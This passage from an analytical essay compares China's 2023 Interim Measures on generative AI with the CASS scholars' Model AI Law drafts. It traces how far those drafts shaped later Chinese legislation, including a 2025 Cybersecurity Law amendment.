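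Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, expected overlapping filing requirements and security assessments to make companies' compliance programmes harder to run. The draft's wording supports his view. Article 39 requires developers and providers to carry out security assessments under "relevant national regulations", almost the same phrase that had caused confusion in the Interim Measures. The draft does not repeal the existing assessments, so a company could file quickly under Article 44 and the CAC could still test its model under the older rules.

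### One chatbot's route to launch

Under Article 6 of the April draft, a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would have had to submit a security assessment to the national CAC and file its algorithm before launching the service. The article set no deadline for the CAC to respond to the assessment.

Under the Interim Measures as applied, the company files its algorithm online and then goes through large-model filing with the provincial office. It prepares its question bank and keyword library, lets officials test the chatbot, and retrains the model if they are dissatisfied. It can launch once it has its filing number. Based on the Beijing average, this might take about two months. If the company had built its chatbot on another firm's filed model, it could have registered locally instead.

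Under the Model AI Law, the company could launch the chatbot at once if it was not on the negative list and the company had done its own security tests. The company would have to file within ten working days and, if its documents were complete, would receive a filing number within another 30 working days. By then, the public could have been using the chatbot for eight weeks. If officials found a significant risk, they could summon the company under Article 54, demand changes and, if they thought the service might cause harm, suspend it.

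If chatbots of this kind were on the list, the company would have needed a permit before it started developing the model. A complete application could take about ten weeks, not much longer than large-model filing takes now. The company would also have to apply again whenever a technical improvement or a new use changed the chatbot's risks. Article 29 does not specify how large the change must be. For a company that updates its model every few weeks, reapplying could be more of a burden than getting the first permit.

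## How far the commentary reached the Model AI Law and national legislation

The regulators' influence on the CASS scholars' Model AI Law is much easier to show than any influence of the scholars on the regulators. The Model AI Law repeats some wording from the July 2023 text. That text included much of what critics of the April draft had asked for, but this is not enough to conclude that the CASS scholars influenced the changes. China still has no AI statute that the Model AI Law could have shaped.

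### Who softened the April draft

The CAC's quick approval in May left little time for outside comments, but a scholar could still have influenced the text in June through one of the other ministries. There is no published account of the Institute of Law doing so.

Kawashima suspects that resistance from AI companies and other ministries influenced the final text, though he acknowledges that he is inferring this resistance. The best-documented objections are the two raised at the Renmin conference. Baidu's vice-president argued that regulators should at first concentrate on illegal uses of the technology and worry less about the accuracy of its output. Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer, said that requiring all data and answers to be truthful conflicted with how generative models work. The final text relaxes both requirements, but almost anyone who understood language models would have raised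 the same problem, so we can't tell from the changes whose objections influenced them.

Kawashima also treats the six extra signatures as support for his theory of a fight inside the state. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sheehan describes adding co-signatories at the final stage as the CAC's usual practice, which gives other agencies a stake in the rules and helps with enforcement. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, shows that the CAC also issued the drafts of its two earlier algorithm regulations alone, then finalised them with two or three other bodies.

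The planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, the education ministry and the science and technology ministry signed the 2023 rules, having signed neither of the earlier regulations. At least the planning commission and the science ministry have good reasons to want a strong AI industry. Kawashima is probably right about the ministries, though their signatures prove only that they accepted the result.

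Sheehan's 2024 study also includes a case that suggests what good evidence of influence would look like, because each step left a public record. In 2020 a Chinese magazine, drawing on research by labour sociologists, described how delivery apps' algorithms were putting riders in danger. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into the rules on recommendation algorithms.

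The Institute's lawyers left no similar record for the generative AI rules. Sheehan's 2023 list of notable scholars includes one person from CASS, Sun Ping, but she is a communication scholar and not a member of the Institute of Law. The lawyers' absence from the list isn't decisive, since Sheehan published it three days before the final Measures came out.

### What the Model AI Law copied and what it added

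Article 3 of the Model AI Law, in the Chinese text that DigiChina reproduces, closely follows Article 3 of the Interim Measures. It keeps "inclusive and prudent" and repeats word for word a phrase about combining the promotion of innovation with governing by law (促进创新和依法治理相结合). It changes "equal weight" for development and security to "coordinate" (统筹), and it omits the grading by risk, which the team turned into the permit and filing system of Article 23.

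Phrases like these appear in many official documents, so a shared one is weak evidence. Article 14 is better evidence because its opening sentence, list of banned content and clause on business ethics all follow Article 4 of the Measures almost exactly.

The Model AI Law team almost certainly worked from the final Measures, which had been public for 33 days when the team published its own draft. The business ethics clause also supports this. The April draft of the Measures, as Kawashima summarises it, prohibited companies from using their advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to compete unfairly. The July text extended the ban to monopolistic conduct, and the Model AI Law includes that extension.

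The team may well have had a long draft already and added the regulators' language once it was available, since it probably did not write a 73-article law in those 33 days. Article 63, which sets the fine for working without a permit, refers to Article 32 for the permit requirement, but the requirement is in Article 24. Drafters make this kind of mistake when they move articles around and forget to correct the references.

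Article 14 of the Model AI Law copies only part of Article 4 of the Measures. It leaves out the ban on discrimination and the duty of transparency, which the drafters rewrote as separate articles. It also adds a duty to protect consumers and workers, whom Article 4 doesn't mention.

The Model AI Law's permit list, separate duties for developers, presumption of fault and penalties have no counterpart in the Measures. Under Article 61, a company could be fined up to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue for a serious violation, while the highest fine in the April draft of the Measures was 100,000 yuan. Article 61 is hard to reconcile with a view of the Model AI Law as simply the industry-friendly alternative to the CAC.

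The same draft gives companies several ways to avoid punishment. Article 55 requires the authority to list minor violations that it will not penalise. Article 56 sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can have reduced duties and liability. Under Article 69, a company whose compliance programme passes an evaluation avoids administrative penalties, and prosecutors may decide not to charge it even if it has committed a crime. The team seems to have wanted to reserve large penalties for companies that made no effort to comply.

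Some of the draft's additions to the Measures have parallels in the European Union's AI Act, so the ideas did not necessarily start at CASS. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Jason Zhou compares the draft's risk-based approach to the EU law, and Hunter Dorwart notes that the EU law also sorts those it covers into categories such as providers and users.

The drafters' stated reasons are general. One is the aim of balancing safety and development. The other is Wang Jun's more commercial argument, reported by the writer Johanna Costigan in the same forum, that consumers' distrust of AI limits how far the industry can grow. This argument supports the rights to an explanation and to compensation reasonably well, since they give customers something to rely on, but it does little to justify requiring a permit before research begins, which customers would hardly notice. Neither reason explains why the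 team kept some of the Measures' wording and dropped the rest.

### Versions 1.1 to 3.0

On 7 September 2023, the team published version 1.1 of the Model AI Law, 23 days after the first version. According to a short notice by the law firm Akin Gump, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the new version dealt with safety and how to distribute responsibilities.

Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024 and made larger changes. It has 80 articles in much the same chapters. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), the team's multilingual edition, still describes a system of licensing and registration based on a negative list, so version 2.0 kept the basic choice between a permit and a filing.

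Kawashima notes that version 2.0 did change the criteria for the list, adding social stability to the harms that officials must consider when they decide what needs a permit. He expects China to give more weight to threats to party rule and stability than to the violations of individual rights that concern the EU. Version 1.0 had dropped the public-opinion test, but with social stability among the criteria, officials could put a chatbot on the permit list for much the same reasons that now make it subject to a security assessment.

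Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that version 2.0 adds duties for state bodies and platform operators and creates an expert committee on AI ethics. At least four of the paper's five authors also appear among the creators of version 3.0, so they are well placed to describe the draft but are not neutral about it.

Most of the other changes help developers. Kawashima lists public project funding, tax relief, special zones for AI and a first article that makes promoting AI the law's main purpose. Version 2.0 also proposes a statutory licence and fair-use rules for intellectual property, whereas the Measures only require providers not to infringe it. References to open source rise from two to 17. *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), a report on the launch in the state-run Global Times, also identified open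 source and intellectual property as the main additions.

Any explanation of the team's changes is partly guesswork. A month earlier, on 16 March 2024, a group of scholars that included experts from CAICT had released a rival draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It differs mainly in having no negative list and in putting extra duties on "critical AI" without requiring a permit first.

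Kawashima thinks the rival draft may have inspired version 2.0's new statement of purpose and its funding and tax articles. A month is long enough to add a few articles. But Zhou Hui defended tax relief for safety spending at length in his 2024 article, and his argument about the platforms' self-interest doesn't depend on the rival draft. Version 2.0 also covers open source much more fully, possibly in response to Qiheng Chen, who criticised version 1.0 on this point in August 2023. The timing fits, though many people in China's AI industry would have wanted the same change.

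Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum held by the China Law Society's research association for internet and information law. Yang Xingfang (2025), in the *Legal Daily* article *智能向善的新解法*, names ethics governance at every stage of a technology's life and a mechanism for reviewing and adjusting policies as two new features. The review mechanism would suit a field where the CAC had to replace its deep synthesis rules as the main instrument for chatbots within months.

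*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, still describes risk-based licensing. Its 30 listed creators include Wang Jun, so at least two of the people behind the first version were still involved. Every major version has kept the permit system, even though the rival group showed that a scholars' draft could omit one.

### The national AI law

On 6 June 2023, the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which included an AI law. The Model AI Law appeared ten weeks later, so the scholars were responding to the plan rather than prompting it. Wang and colleagues report that the State Council's 2024 plan again listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese statutes. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan was vaguer, listing projects related to the "healthy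 development" of AI only for preparatory work.

The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed the bill by name and mentioned only advancing legislative work on AI's healthy development. The State Council had published no draft of its own by February 2025, when Kawashima's study came out.

Disagreement among scholars can't have helped. A Beijing university journal ran a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Its contributors came from both drafting groups and included Cheng Ying of CAICT. The editors wrote that most academics wanted to speed up AI legislation but still disputed its aims, structure and specific rules. The symposium shows that Zhou was among the people debating these questions, who included one of the April draft's known critics. That makes influence possible but is far from showing that it happened.

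The legislature took a much smaller step. On 28 October 2025, its Standing Committee approved an amendment that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

Jin Xin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, quotes the new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, under which the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Article 20 is a statement of policy. It doesn't create a permit or a new AI office, and it has no rule on who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

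Article 10 of the Model AI Law also promises support for research, data and computing power, but this is weak evidence of even partial success for the scholars, because Article 6 of the Interim Measures had made similar promises a month earlier. Jin also quotes Zhao Peng, a law professor in Beijing, who says the amendment reflects the need to "coordinate development and security", a phrase the team also used in its own Article 3. By 2026 the phrase was too common to show where a text came from.

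CASS had a similar experience with Zhou Hanhua's 2005 privacy draft, little of which was kept in the 2021 law. Mingli Shi recalls in Webster and Zhou's forum that Zhou Hanhua was also among the scholars who wanted a new data protection agency, but the legislature gave the coordinating role to the CAC. The proposed National AI Office faces the same obstacle, since the CAC already runs the filing system.

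Zhou Hui's team also began with less official backing than the 2005 team, which worked at the government's request. Zhou's draft came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics and regulation. But Zhou's team has revised its draft several times, which should keep it from becoming as outdated as the privacy draft did.

Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about the precedent. They write that experts substantially shaped the personal information law, citing DigiChina's interview with Zhou Hanhua. In its summary of that interview, however, DigiChina reports that little of the 2005 text survived. Both can be true if scholars helped with later drafts, but in that case their influence came from taking part when officials finally wrote the law, much more than from publishing a complete draft statute years earlier.

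Meanwhile, the CAC has continued to regulate one type of service at a time. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. In a January 2026 commentary, Jia and Long of Han Kun observed that China had no statute specifically on AI, so the CAC had to base the draft on other laws, including the Civil Code. Standards bodies also released a second version of the national AI safety governance framework in September 2025, a year after the first, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

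Calls for a statute have continued at the Institute of Law. Wang Yi (2026), a scholar there, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that China's scattered AI rules leave gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others because they lack a common purpose. Wang Yi wants a dedicated AI law whose purpose is to build trust, an idea close to Wang Jun's argument about consumers three years earlier. In October 2026, the CAC was still adding chatbots to its register under the "interim" rules of 2023.
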